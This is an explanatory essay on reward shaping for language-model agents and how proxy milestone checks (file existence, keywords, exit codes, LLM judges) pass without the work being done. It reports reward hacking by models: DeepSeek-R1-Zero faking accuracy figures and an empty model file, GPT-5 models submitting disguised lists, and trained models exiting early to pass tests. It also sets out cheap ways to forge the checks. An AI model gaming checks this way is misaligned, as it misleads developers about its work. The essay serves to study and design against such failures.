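# Proxy checks and false-positive milestones in shaped rewards for AI agents

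## Milestones, potentials and the checks behind them

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through tools. It writes a command, receives the output and uses it to choose its next action. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning. They let the agent attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. On long tasks, a single score at the end provides little information, so many developers also reward milestones, such as finding the right file or fixing a failing test.

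A milestone check is a program that tests whether the agent has reached a milestone. Many are proxy checks, which test for a visible sign of progress, such as a file existing or a keyword appearing, rather than the progress itself. A false positive occurs when a check passes although the agent has not reached the milestone. The harm this does depends on the check, the reward formula and the training method. A false positive can cancel out of the reward entirely, or it can become the main thing the agent learns to produce.

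### Why pass or fail teaches so little

A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the starting state until the agent submits its work or runs out of budget. *TRACE* (2026) describes it as the model's own text, its tool calls and the tools' outputs, followed by a final answer. Rollouts can be long. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of command-line tasks, the average run lasted 88.9 minutes and used 9.8 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

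According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the environment typically runs a verifier after each attempt and returns a reward of 1 if the agent has solved the task and 0 otherwise. Here, "strict verifier" means a verifier that tests the whole task and determines the main reward.

Agents are trained to increase the return, the sum of all rewards in a rollout. Later rewards may count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, making the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives in forty steps counts for about 0.13 now. Many agent-training systems set γ = 1, which means no discounting.

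*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a pass/fail return leaves out. A user asks an agent to move the wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other two alarms, "Gym" and "Work". Attempt A reads the list of alarms and declares the task done. Attempt B moves the wake-up alarm and switches off Gym, but forgets Work. Both get 0, so the return doesn't show that B did most of the task or which of its steps were useful. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can also reach a correct answer after several pointless tool calls, and that a single early mistake can make an otherwise sensible rollout fail. In both cases, the final reward treats every step in the rollout alike.

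Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TEV* that if an agent solves a task 5% of the time and the training run samples eight rollouts, all eight fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. At a 1% success rate, the figure is 92%. Popular training methods score each rollout against the others of the same task, so when all eight score zero, there is no difference to learn from.

Success rates that low are common at the start of training. Before Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on the tasks they had built, it fully solved 3.2% of them, and 52% of its rollouts used up their token budget before submitting anything. Stronger models also struggled with long tasks. Across the 17 frontier models in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the mean pass rate in July 2026 was 6.4%, and the best model reached 28.3%. Newer models will have changed these numbers, but the argument still holds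 because it depends on how often the model in training passes the tasks its developers want it to learn.

### Paying for progress

The common remedy is to give every state of the task a number, called the potential and written Φ, that is meant to measure progress. The simplest way to build Φ is to take a list of milestone checks, give each a weight, and add up the weights of those that pass. Ma and colleagues use equal weights, so their Φ is the fraction of checks passed.

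The agent then earns the change in potential at each step. If a step takes the task from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = λ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)],

where the coefficient λ sets how large these payments are relative to the main reward. In the alarm example there are three checks, γ is 1 and the scale is 0.5. Moving the wake-up alarm raises Φ from 0 to 1/3 and earns 0.167, and switching off Gym earns another 0.167. Attempt B ends with 0.333, attempt A with 0, and an attempt that did everything would end with 1.5 (1 from the strict verifier and 0.5 from progress). Training can now tell all of them apart.

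Rewarding the change in potential, rather than every forward step, guards against an agent repeating the same progress for more reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the standard case, a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward repeatedly. Under the formula above, with γ = 1, a loop back to the same state earns exactly zero in total, because the gains and losses along the way cancel (the sum telescopes). An agent that breaks a finished piece of work and then repairs it also gains nothing.

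The formula goes back to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), in which Ng, Harada and Russell proved that rewards of this form leave the best way of doing a task unchanged, under conditions that matter for agents. They also showed how to build potentials from rough estimates of distance to the goal or from lists of subgoals. Language models now often build the potentials. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to write Φ as Python code for robot-control tasks. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro to propose subgoals for web tasks and to judge whether the agent has completed them.

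Nothing in the formula tests whether Φ is right. It takes whatever number it gets.

### State, reading and reward

The true task state, the check's result and the reward are distinct and can fail to match, but a phrase like "the agent was rewarded for finishing the report" easily conflates them. The true task state is the facts about the files, databases or accounts the agent is working on. The check's result is a pass or a fail, meant to reflect that state. The reward is the amount the formula assigns based on that result.

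A check's reading can differ most from the true state when the check cannot see that state at all. In the web tasks of Wang and colleagues, the true state includes databases on the server, but the model that judges success receives only the instruction, the agent's past actions, and the final page, with a screenshot if there is one. If the page displays "order saved" but the database holds no order, the judge is unlikely to detect the error. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) also relies on observable changes. In a simulated web shop, its milestone indicator fires when the agent moves to a page nearer the target product.

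Designers can narrow the gap by choosing what to measure. Ma and colleagues measure progress by the environment's state and ignore whether a tool call returned successfully, so a query that works but changes nothing earns no reward. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards coding agents partly for finding the files relevant to a bug. A file counts for 0.2 once its path appears in search results and for 1 once its contents have been shown to the agent. The score depends on what the agent received rather than the command it typed, so a read command that returns "file not found" earns no credit.

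Even so, that check measures only whether the agent has been shown the right file, and an agent can open a file and ignore its contents. When that happens, a pass is correct if the milestone is "the file's contents have reached the agent", but it is a false positive if the milestone is "the agent has located the bug". Whether a pass is a false positive always depends on the state the milestone was meant to detect, and developers often don't write that state down.

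For the same reason, a high potential on a failed task does not prove that any check gave a false positive. Wang and colleagues compared completed subgoals with final success and found a precision of 0.79, meaning that about one in five rollouts in which the judge marked every subgoal complete still failed the task. The judge may have misread some of these rollouts, and in others the agent may have reached every subgoal on an incomplete list. The precision figure does not distinguish between these cases. Hu and colleagues report a clearer case, in which an agent built a complete and correct data warehouse but ran out of context before submitting it. Its potential of 1 was accurate, even though its strict reward was 0.

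A developer also has to choose how a passed check affects the reward. The developer can reward it once, reward it again at every step while it keeps passing, reward it only if the strict verifier later passes, or just log it without reward. This choice determines how much reward a false positive earns.

### An agent that reconciles invoices

Suppose an agent must reconcile a month of invoices by matching each one to a payment and listing those that do not match. It has a folder of invoice and bank files, and must write a script (the pipeline) that does the matching, save the result as report.csv, and write a short summary. The developer sets up three checks to reward progress.

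| Weight in Φ | What the check tests | What the developer wants to know | Cheapest way to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | report.csv exists | The agent has produced the list of matches | Create an empty file |
| 0.3 | The summary contains "reconciled" | The agent has settled the accounts and explained the result | Write a one-line summary with that word in it |
| 0.4 | The pipeline exits with code 0 | The matching script works | Run a script that does nothing |

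An exit code is the number a program returns to the operating system when it stops, and 0 conventionally means that it reported no error. The folder starts without a report, summary or pipeline, so Φ starts at 0. The shaping coefficient λ is 0.25, the value Hu and colleagues use. Separately, a strict verifier that the agent cannot inspect compares the submitted matches with the correct ones. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct reconciliation and 0 for anything else.

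An empty file, a one-line summary and a script that does nothing bring Φ to 1. The agent has not matched a single invoice.

All three checks seem reasonable, because an agent that does the work properly will save a report, use the word "reconciled" and run a script that exits cleanly. A developer who tested them only on honest attempts, good and bad, might well find that high Φ went with good work and conclude that the checks were fine.

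A false positive can be accidental or induced. It is accidental if, for example, someone left last month's report.csv in the folder and the file check passes before the agent does anything. It is induced if the agent's own action makes the check pass, as with the empty file. The agent need not intend to deceive; it may create the output file first and then get stuck. Reward hacking is the broader term for raising the measured reward without achieving the goal it was supposed to measure. A clear example is an agent that learns to produce the three empty artefacts on every attempt.

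### Two systems that pay agents for progress

The invoice checks are an invention, and a deliberately weak one. The payment scheme around them is in current use, with much better checks.

Hu and colleagues, at Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, built 1,170 long computer tasks in which a scorer grades the agent's workspace after every turn. For each task, a program generates a complete correct solution, hidden from the agent, and then derives the damaged input files the agent receives, so the scorer can compare partial work with a known right answer. In one task, the agent turns six months of messy retail data into a clean database. Its milestones begin with a readable file and a correct table structure, continue with the individual tables and the links between them, and end with totals and a final summary. A milestone can earn no more credit than the lowest-scoring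 milestone it depends on, so correct-looking totals based on a wrong sales table earn nothing.

After training, the share of attempts in which the 27-billion-parameter model fully solved a task rose from 12% to 16% on one set of 18 computing and mathematics tasks, and from 4% to 10% on a harder set of the same size. These gains combine the effects of the new tasks and the new reward. In a comparison on a smaller model that held the tasks fixed, the average score on the first set was 0.29 with progress rewards and 0.25 with pass/fail reward alone, which was no better than before training. This result is encouraging, but with 18 tasks it is only weak evidence.

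Ma and colleagues, several of them at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, base their reward on the existing tests in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps where a list of executable tests determines whether a task succeeded. During training, they rerun the tests after every turn and reward the agent for the change in the fraction passed. Their 4-billion-parameter model completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, against 67.5% for the best method that used only the final outcome. At 35 billion parameters, the two were nearly equal (78.7% against 78.5%), which fits the idea that progress rewards help most where a model often fails.

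The classical method, from Ng and colleagues, sets the potential of the final state to zero, but both systems leave that potential in the agent's total reward.

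## What the shaping guarantee requires, and where a false milestone leaves reward

Adding up the shaping rewards over one rollout shows what that leftover potential is worth. Suppose the rollout starts in state s₀, passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, and ends after T steps in s_T. Later payments count for less, so the agent collects

step 1: λ[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)]

step 2: λ[γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)]

step 3: λ[γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]

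and so on up to step T. The agent gains γΦ(s₁) in step 1 and loses it in step 2. It gains γ²Φ(s₂) in step 2 and loses it in step 3. Every potential in the middle of the rollout cancels this way, and only the first and the last have nothing to cancel against. If G is the return without shaping, the return with shaping is

G′ = G + λ[γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)].

If an invoice check wrongly starts passing at step 10 and stops passing at step 12, the error has no effect on the return. The starting potential Φ(s₀) doesn't matter either, because every rollout of a task starts from the same state and so has the same amount subtracted from its return. The final potential does matter, because it depends on what the agent did. If the developer follows the formula exactly, a false milestone can leave reward only through the final potential.

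### Why the potential need not be true

Ng and colleagues proved that shaping rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged (a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions). Their proof uses the quantity Q(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Writing R for the ordinary reward and E for an average over possible next states s′, Q satisfies

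Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. Subtract λΦ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γλΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − λΦ(s) = E[R + λ(γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − λΦ(s′))].

This is the original equation with the shaped reward in place of R and Q − λΦ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, λΦ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change. The same identity holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too.

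The proof depends on the form of the reward, not the accuracy of Φ, so the guarantee holds even for a potential that gives full marks to an empty file. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a shaping reward that depends on the transition but lacks this form changes the best policy in some environments. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that this converse still holds even if the designer needs the guarantee only for a much smaller set of environments.

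The theorem requires the final potential to disappear from the comparison between policies. In a task that never ends, discounting ensures this if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows. With γ = 0.99 and Φ at most 1, this term is below 0.007 after 500 steps.

If Φ stays at 1, the shaping reward at each step is λ(γ − 1), a small loss. Over an endless future, the discounted losses add up to exactly λ, which cancels the amount the agent gained when Φ rose to 1. If the rollout stops, the losses stop too, and the agent keeps whatever part of the gain they have not yet cancelled.

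For rollouts that end, the remedy is to set Φ(s_T) = 0, so that the last step subtracts all the potential the agent has built up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of what happens otherwise. From one state, an agent can move to either of two end states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent should prefer the second whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. If both final potentials are set to zero, the two are worth 100 and 0, and the agent should prefer the first again.

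Skipping the last shaping reward does not work. Grześ suggested this in earlier work and explains in the 2017 paper why it fails. The sum of shaping rewards then stops one step earlier, so the agent keeps the potential of the second-to-last state. The last step has to deduct that potential.

This condition is easy to overlook because Ng and colleagues assumed, in the undiscounted case, a single end state that every policy eventually reaches. The potential of that state is the same for every rollout, so it can't change how rollouts rank. A computer-using agent, however, can stop with its files in any of a vast number of arrangements, each with its own potential.

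Even when the guarantee holds, a false potential can harm training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q estimates have Φ added to them. For such learners, a false milestone acts as a wrong initial estimate. The agent heads for the empty file at first, and experience gradually corrects the estimate.

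Even with the guarantee, learning can take a long time. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each square as the potential, which ought to be the best possible guidance. The agent learned quickly when its Q estimates started at 0 or 0.01, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. If a perfect potential can fail to help, a false one can waste a training run. Language-model agents also train for a limited number of updates, and many of their training methods keep no Q estimates, so we can infer little about the model at the end of the run from a guarantee about the eventual best policy.

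### A numerical check with only one way to finish

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) apply the theorem to potentials that a language model supplies. The model gives a score from 0 to 1 for how close an agent is to its current subgoal, and Φ is that score times a constant. They conclude that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the set of best policies, and they test this on a small example.

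The example has three states and two actions. "Forward" takes the agent from s₀ to s₁ and from s₁ to s₂, where the rollout ends, and the second move earns 1. "Stay" costs 0.1 and puts the agent back in s₀. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to move forward twice, for a return of 0.9. Hounwanou and colleagues recalculated the best policy under four potentials, including an adversarial one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the ordinary reward. Moving forward twice was still the best policy under all four.

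One of the four potentials assigns 1 to every state, and the paper reports a shaped return of 0.71 for it. The telescoped formula gives the same number, 0.9 + 0.81 − 1, where 0.81 is γ²Φ(s₂). The calculation therefore kept the final potential, since setting it to zero would have given −0.1. In this example, the γ²Φ(s₂) term is nearly as large as the value of the whole task, although the paper describes it as a "vanishing" tail.

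The best policy stayed the best because of how the example is built. Of the four policies, only moving forward twice ends the rollout. The other three loop forever, so their final potentials vanish, and the best of them returns about −0.47 before shaping. Keeping the final potential adds 0.81Φ(s₂) to the return of the policy that was already the best, so no positive value of Φ(s₂) could change the result. That would take a value below about −1.7.

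Adding a second way for the episode to end is enough to show the problem. Suppose the agent can also give up, which takes one step from s₀ and earns no reward, and that the give-up state has potential 2 while the real goal has potential 1. Leaving out Φ(s₀), which both options share, giving up returns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and finishing the task returns 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the best policy is now to give up.

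The theorem still holds, because it concerns endless discounted tasks. But the example doesn't support extending it to rollouts that end, which are what developers train agents on.

### What forged invoices earn

The same arithmetic applies to the invoice agent, which can raise Φ from 0 to 1 by forging all three files. As before, λ is 0.25. Suppose an honest attempt takes 50 steps and a correct reconciliation passes all three checks, while an honest failure passes only the file check and ends at Φ = 0.3.

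| Rollout | γ = 1, final potential zeroed | γ = 1, final potential kept | γ = 0.99, final potential kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge everything, stop at step 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.238 |
| Forge everything, stop at step 50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.151 |
| Work honestly, fail at step 50 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.045 |
| Work honestly, succeed at step 50 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.762 |

If the developer zeroes the final potential, forging earns nothing, because the agent gains 0.25 when the checks begin to pass and loses it when the rollout ends. If the developer keeps the final potential, a forged rollout earns more than three times as much as an honest failure.

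Discounting doesn't remove the problem, and it adds an incentive to stop early. An agent with a potential of 1 loses 0.0025 in reward for each further step, so once it has forged the three files, it earns the most by submitting immediately.

Whether forging beats honest work depends on the chance p that honest work succeeds. With γ = 1, honest work returns 1.25p + 0.075(1 − p) on average, which exceeds the forger's 0.25 only when p is above about 15%. With γ = 0.99, the reward for honest work is discounted because it arrives 45 steps later, which raises the threshold to about 27%. Many of the long tasks where developers want to use progress rewards have success rates well below both thresholds.

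This comparison assumes that the agent either reconciles the invoices or forges the checks, but not both. An agent with enough budget can try to reconcile the invoices and then forge any checks that still fail. With γ = 1, this returns 0.25 + p, which is more than either strategy returns alone, so the best policy includes both. The 15% threshold applies when the two strategies compete, for example because the token budget is tight or the model settled into one habit before it had tried the other.

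### Keeping the final potential on purpose

Some developers keep the final potential because zeroing it removes most of what they wanted from progress rewards. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, point out that if the only ordinary reward comes from reaching a goal, zeroing the final potential gives every rollout that misses the goal the same return, however close it came. They therefore keep the potential, accept that the best policy may change, and train a second learner on the unshaped reward to recover the original best policy.

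Hu and colleagues keep it for the same reason but have no second learner. With γ = 1 and a starting potential of 0, their reward for a whole rollout is

R = 1[pass] + λΦ(s_T),

where 1[pass] is 1 if the agent submits and the strict verifier accepts, and 0 otherwise. They state openly that this changes the objective. Zeroing the final potential would bring back the groups of identical rewards from which training learns nothing.

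They argue that the change is limited. With λ = 0.25, a rollout that passes earns 1.25 and one that fails earns at most 0.25, so giving up completion for partial progress never raises the reward of a single rollout. But an agent chooses between policies that sometimes pass and sometimes fail, not between finished rollouts, and a policy that passes less often can have a higher expected reward.

Hu and colleagues derive how far. Let policy 1 solve a task with probability p₁ and policy 2 with a higher probability p₂. Let Φ̄₁ and Φ̄₂ be the average final potentials of their failed rollouts. Policy 1 has an expected reward of p₁(1 + λ) + (1 − p₁)λΦ̄₁, and policy 2 has the same expression with its own numbers. The difference is

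(p₁ − p₂)(1 + λ) + λ[(1 − p₁)Φ̄₁ − (1 − p₂)Φ̄₂].

The less successful policy looks best when its failures all end at Φ = 1 and those of its rival all end at 0. The difference is then (p₁ − p₂)(1 + λ) + λ(1 − p₁), which is positive only if

p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁)/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is largest when p₁ = 0, where it equals λ/(1 + λ), or 0.2 at λ = 0.25. If policy 2 solves the task at least 20 percentage points more often, the reward always favours it. The 15% threshold for the invoice agent follows from the same formula when the forger never succeeds and the other policy's failures end at 0.3 instead of 0.

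A margin of 0.2 is large compared with the success rates in question. Hu and colleagues put an untrained open model's chance of solving a long task at roughly one in ten or lower. On any task where the better policy succeeds less than one time in five, the gap cannot reach 0.2, so the bound excludes nothing and all the protection has to come from the accuracy of Φ.

The bound also relies on correct work always reaching Φ = 1. Hu and colleagues designed their potential to guarantee this, but the invoice checks don't. A correct reconciliation whose summary uses "matched" instead of "reconciled" ends at Φ = 0.7. If correct work can end as low as 0, the margin widens to λ, or 0.25.

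Hu and colleagues reply that any distortion would show up in their results, because they report pass rates under the strict verifier and include a control model trained on pass/fail reward alone. The 9-billion-parameter model passed 7% of attempts with progress rewards and 6% without, which is reasonable evidence against a large loss. But over 18 tasks with five attempts each, the difference is about one attempt, so the comparison could easily miss a modest distortion. It also used a carefully built potential, so it doesn't show what would happen with keyword checks.

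### Rollouts cut off before the deduction

Agents often stop because they run out of tokens or turns. If the developer takes the potential back only when the agent uses the submit command, the deduction never happens in those rollouts. Müller and Kudenko stress that the potential must be zero at such a cut-off too, and Grześ likewise says that whatever state a rollout stops in is a final state, even if the task could have continued.

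The resulting incentive to avoid submitting is worse than a small bonus for failure. Suppose the invoice developer deducts the potential only at submission. An agent with Φ = 1 that submits ends with 1 if its work is correct and 0 if it isn't, so its expected reward is p, the probability that the work is correct. If it instead keeps issuing harmless commands until the budget runs out, it ends with 0.25. Submitting is therefore the better choice only if p is above 25%. This also affects honest agents, including one that has finished the reconciliation but is likely to have made an error somewhere.

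Hu and colleagues also reward agents that never submit, but their reward avoids this problem. A cut-off rollout earns λΦ(s_T), and a submitted one earns the same plus a possible 1, so submitting never lowers the reward. In one group of eight rollouts that they graded turn by turn, six never submitted, including the one that had built a complete data warehouse, so the final potential was the entire reward for those six.

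### Checks whose result changes between two payments

The cancellation in the middle of a rollout depends on a detail of bookkeeping. Each state between the first and the last enters the sum twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, and the two readings of Φ have to be equal. If they differ, the state at step t leaves behind

λγᵗ × (reading on arrival − reading on departure).

Setting the final potential to zero does nothing about these leftovers, because they arise in the middle.

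A language-model judge can easily give different readings of the same summary if the training program calls it afresh each time. It may pass the summary on arrival and fail it a moment later, and the agent keeps the difference. If both readings come from the same distribution, gains and losses balance on average, so they add noise but no systematic bonus. The program can avoid this noise by storing the first reading and using it twice.

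Many developers count a milestone as permanently reached once its check has passed, even if the agent later deletes the file. The potential then depends on past events as well as the current files. The theorem still applies if the state includes the record of passed milestones, as it does in a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks which task events have occurred. Bahrpeyma classifies such potentials as fixed functions on an enlarged state, to which the ordinary theory applies.

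If milestone credit is permanent, the judge's errors are random, and the developer keeps the final potential, an agent can raise its expected reward just by taking more turns. Suppose the judge wrongly passes an unfinished milestone 5% of the time, independently at each call. After 20 calls, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a single false pass is enough to earn the credit.

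In the method of Hounwanou and colleagues, this kind of leftover is systematic. Their potential Φ(s, g) depends on the current subgoal g as well as the state, and their algorithm computes both terms of each shaping reward with the subgoal from before any switch. Say the agent has just finished "pick up the key", and the language model scores it at 1 on that subgoal. The agent receives credit for this score on arrival. The algorithm then switches to "open the door", on which the agent scores 0, and the next shaping reward subtracts this 0 instead of the earlier 1. The agent therefore keeps the full credit for the first subgoal.

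Their proof assumes that the sum telescopes, which it does only while the subgoal stays the same. The algorithm also requests a new plan at regular intervals and after failures, and each new plan can leave a further amount that does not cancel. A false high score on one subgoal, followed by a switch to another, therefore yields reward even in an endless discounted task. The correct version uses the new subgoal in the arrival term, so that the potential added on arrival is the same one subtracted at the next step. Bahrpeyma gives the general rule for potentials that change during training: the shaping reward is γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s), where Φ_new is the version subtracted at the next step.

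Hounwanou and colleagues could not have noticed this in their training runs, because they had switched shaping off to save computing time and the agent never advanced past its first subgoal.

### A proxy inside the main reward

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves whichever policy is best for the ordinary return G, so if G itself contains the false check, shaping preserves the wrong policy.

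Suppose the invoice developer drops the strict verifier and gives the main reward of 1 whenever all three checks pass. The forger now gets that reward for an empty file. Setting the final potential to zero still correctly removes the extra 0.25, but the 1 remains because it comes from the main reward.

A subtler version occurs when the progress score and the final verdict share code or tests, as in Ma and colleagues' AppWorld training. Sharing tests keeps progress and success from conflicting, but a test that passes wrongly raises both. Hu and colleagues require the progress scorer and the strict verifier to have no code in common, so that a bug in one does not carry over to the other. Both programs still compare the agent's work with the same hidden solution, so an error in that solution could make both wrong.

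### Paying for the same milestone every turn

Some developers reward the potential itself, λΦ(s), at every turn instead of its change, so the shaping terms no longer cancel. If the invoice agent has forged its three files by turn 3 and idles until turn 50, it collects 0.25 on each of 48 turns, 12 in total, compared with a main reward of 1 for doing the job. An agent that finishes the work honestly and submits at turn 20 gives up thirty turns of shaping reward. The incentive to stall is just as strong when the milestones are real, but a false positive lets the agent start collecting much earlier.

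Rewarding gains without penalizing losses has a similar effect. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that were not differences of a potential. In a simplified version of the circling bicycle example, each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back then give 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever eventually earns more than one that reaches the goal. If a move back also subtracts 3, the pair gives 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping. In the invoice task, an agent could repeatedly delete and recreate report.csv, earning 0.075 each time.

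Hu and colleagues tested giving reward at every turn on their 9-billion-parameter model. Compared with rewarding changes in the potential, this produced longer rollouts, and more of them ran out of context before submitting. The average score was the same at 0.29, but the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts was 6% (one of 18 tasks) instead of 11% (two). The version with reward at every turn also gave earlier actions no credit for later progress, so the comparison changed two things at once. The longer rollouts are stronger evidence than the scores because the arithmetic predicts them, and they appeared with a potential that Hu and colleagues had built to be accurate.

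## How file, keyword and exit-code checks pass without the work

An agent can get reward for a false milestone only if the milestone's check passes without the work. The reward formula then determines how much it gets. Most milestone checks are one of six kinds, each of which tests for something that usually accompanies the work but can also appear without it.

| Check | What it reads | What a pass should mean | How a pass can be wrong |
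|---|---|---|---|
| A file exists or has the right format | A path, a file size, field names | The agent has produced the result | The file is old, empty or full of invented values |
| A keyword or expected output appears | Text in a message, page or answer | The agent has done or understood what the text describes | The agent can write the text without the work, or the text means the opposite |
| A process exits with code 0 | One number from the operating system | The program works | The program stopped early or tested nothing |
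| A status field says "done" | One field in a record | The work behind the record is complete | The agent can set the field separately from the work |
| The agent has made enough tool calls | A count from the log | The agent has investigated | The calls contributed nothing |
| A language model accepts the milestone | Whatever text the model receives | Anything the developer can describe | The model misreads the text, or the text confuses it |

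The documented cases support different conclusions. If false passes become more common while a developer trains a model against a check, the reward is the likely cause. A finished model that exploits a check during an evaluation shows only that it already tended to do so. Researchers found some other loopholes only by reading or attacking the checking code, and models may never have used them.

### Files

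Checking a file's format as well as its existence helps less than one might expect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computer with a command line. In one task, the agent had to clean a dataset, choose features, split the data, train a small model and evaluate it. The submission checker looked for a saved model file and a report giving three accuracy measures as decimal numbers.

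In one run, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code and found that it never loaded the saved model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero then made up three plausible figures, saved an empty model file and passed every automated check. Its written reasoning described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Thaman's own grader recomputed the results on hidden data and exposed the run as an exploit. The format check only meant that a false pass required making up three numbers rather than just creating an empty file. This was an evaluation, so the model earned no reward for the false pass.

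The program that assigns the main reward can have the same weakness. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, describes a coding benchmark whose verifier writes the final score to a file that another program reads. The agent works in the same sandbox before the verifier starts and can write to the file's folder. If the verifier crashes early, a score the agent left there counts as the result. The auditors demonstrated the attack themselves, so it shows that the loophole exists, but not that an agent would find it during training.

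A file check can pass by accident if the file is left over from an earlier run, is a template supplied with the task, or is an output file that a script opens at the start and never fills.

### Keywords and expected outputs

Keyword checks are easy to write, and benchmark designers have relied heavily on them. In *Mobile-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, key phrases made up 49% of the milestone checks.

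A keyword check can pass a text that means the opposite of what the developer wanted. The invoice developer's check for "reconciled" also passes the sentence "the accounts could not be reconciled", so an agent that honestly reports failure gains 0.3 of potential.

Keyword checks can just as easily miss what they are meant to detect. In *EnvOpt*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write training environments, complete with simulated users and verifiers, and reviewed the results. One draft accepted a request for clarification only if it contained a question mark. In another, the agent had to publish exactly one post and could not undo a mistake. If it published a wrong one, the simulated user kept asking it to try again unless its reply contained one of a few refusal words. The failed attempt earned no reward, but under a scheme that rewards milestones at every turn,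 the extra turns would have added some.

A longer expected output is harder to produce by accident, but an agent may still be able to produce it without the intended work. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, told them which ones went east, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The verifier applied the rule to the same trains and compared the labels. GPT-5-mini submitted lists of the eastbound trains by name, which also give the right labels. GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a rule by naming individual cars.

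Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car and retested the same answer to tell rules from lists. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never submitted lists. The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, whose developers trained them by reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers, submitted them repeatedly.

Those models differ in many other ways, so a training experiment is better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one base model with the same procedure but different verifiers. Midway through training, the model with the ordinary verifier began to earn more reward than it would have earned after renaming, and the gap kept growing. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one kind of logic puzzle, but it shows that a seemingly sound comparison of outputs can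 teach a model to stop looking for rules.

### Exit codes and test results

An exit code reduces a run to one number, and the program being run usually sets that number. A failed run can return 0, the code for success, even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. For example, a shell script normally returns the exit code of its last command. If the invoice pipeline crashes during matching and the script then prints "finished", the script still returns 0.

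Test programs that run the agent's code inside their own process have a similar weakness, because the agent's code can end the process with a success code before the test program records a failure. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning on coding tasks can produce this behaviour in models that already know how the testing environment works.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on 1,461 hard programming-contest problems. Passing a standard test program earned 4 points, and presenting the reasoning in the right format earned up to 1 more. A submission could pass without solving the problem by exiting early, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or adding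 a configuration file that changes how the test program reports failures.

A second evaluator, which did not affect the reward, ran each solution in a separate process and compared the returned values with the correct ones. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of the three mechanisms, passed the standard tests and failed the second evaluator.

In one set of runs where the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before its task) described the three mechanisms, all four models passed the standard tests more often, but their pass rates under the second evaluator stayed near zero. Most of the false passes came from early exits. Instructions not to cheat delayed the hacking and made it somewhat less common, but did not prevent it.

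In another set of runs, the prompt did not mention hacking, but the models had already trained on synthetic documents that described the mechanisms and called them misaligned. All four models still learned to hack, and Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B relied mainly on early exits.

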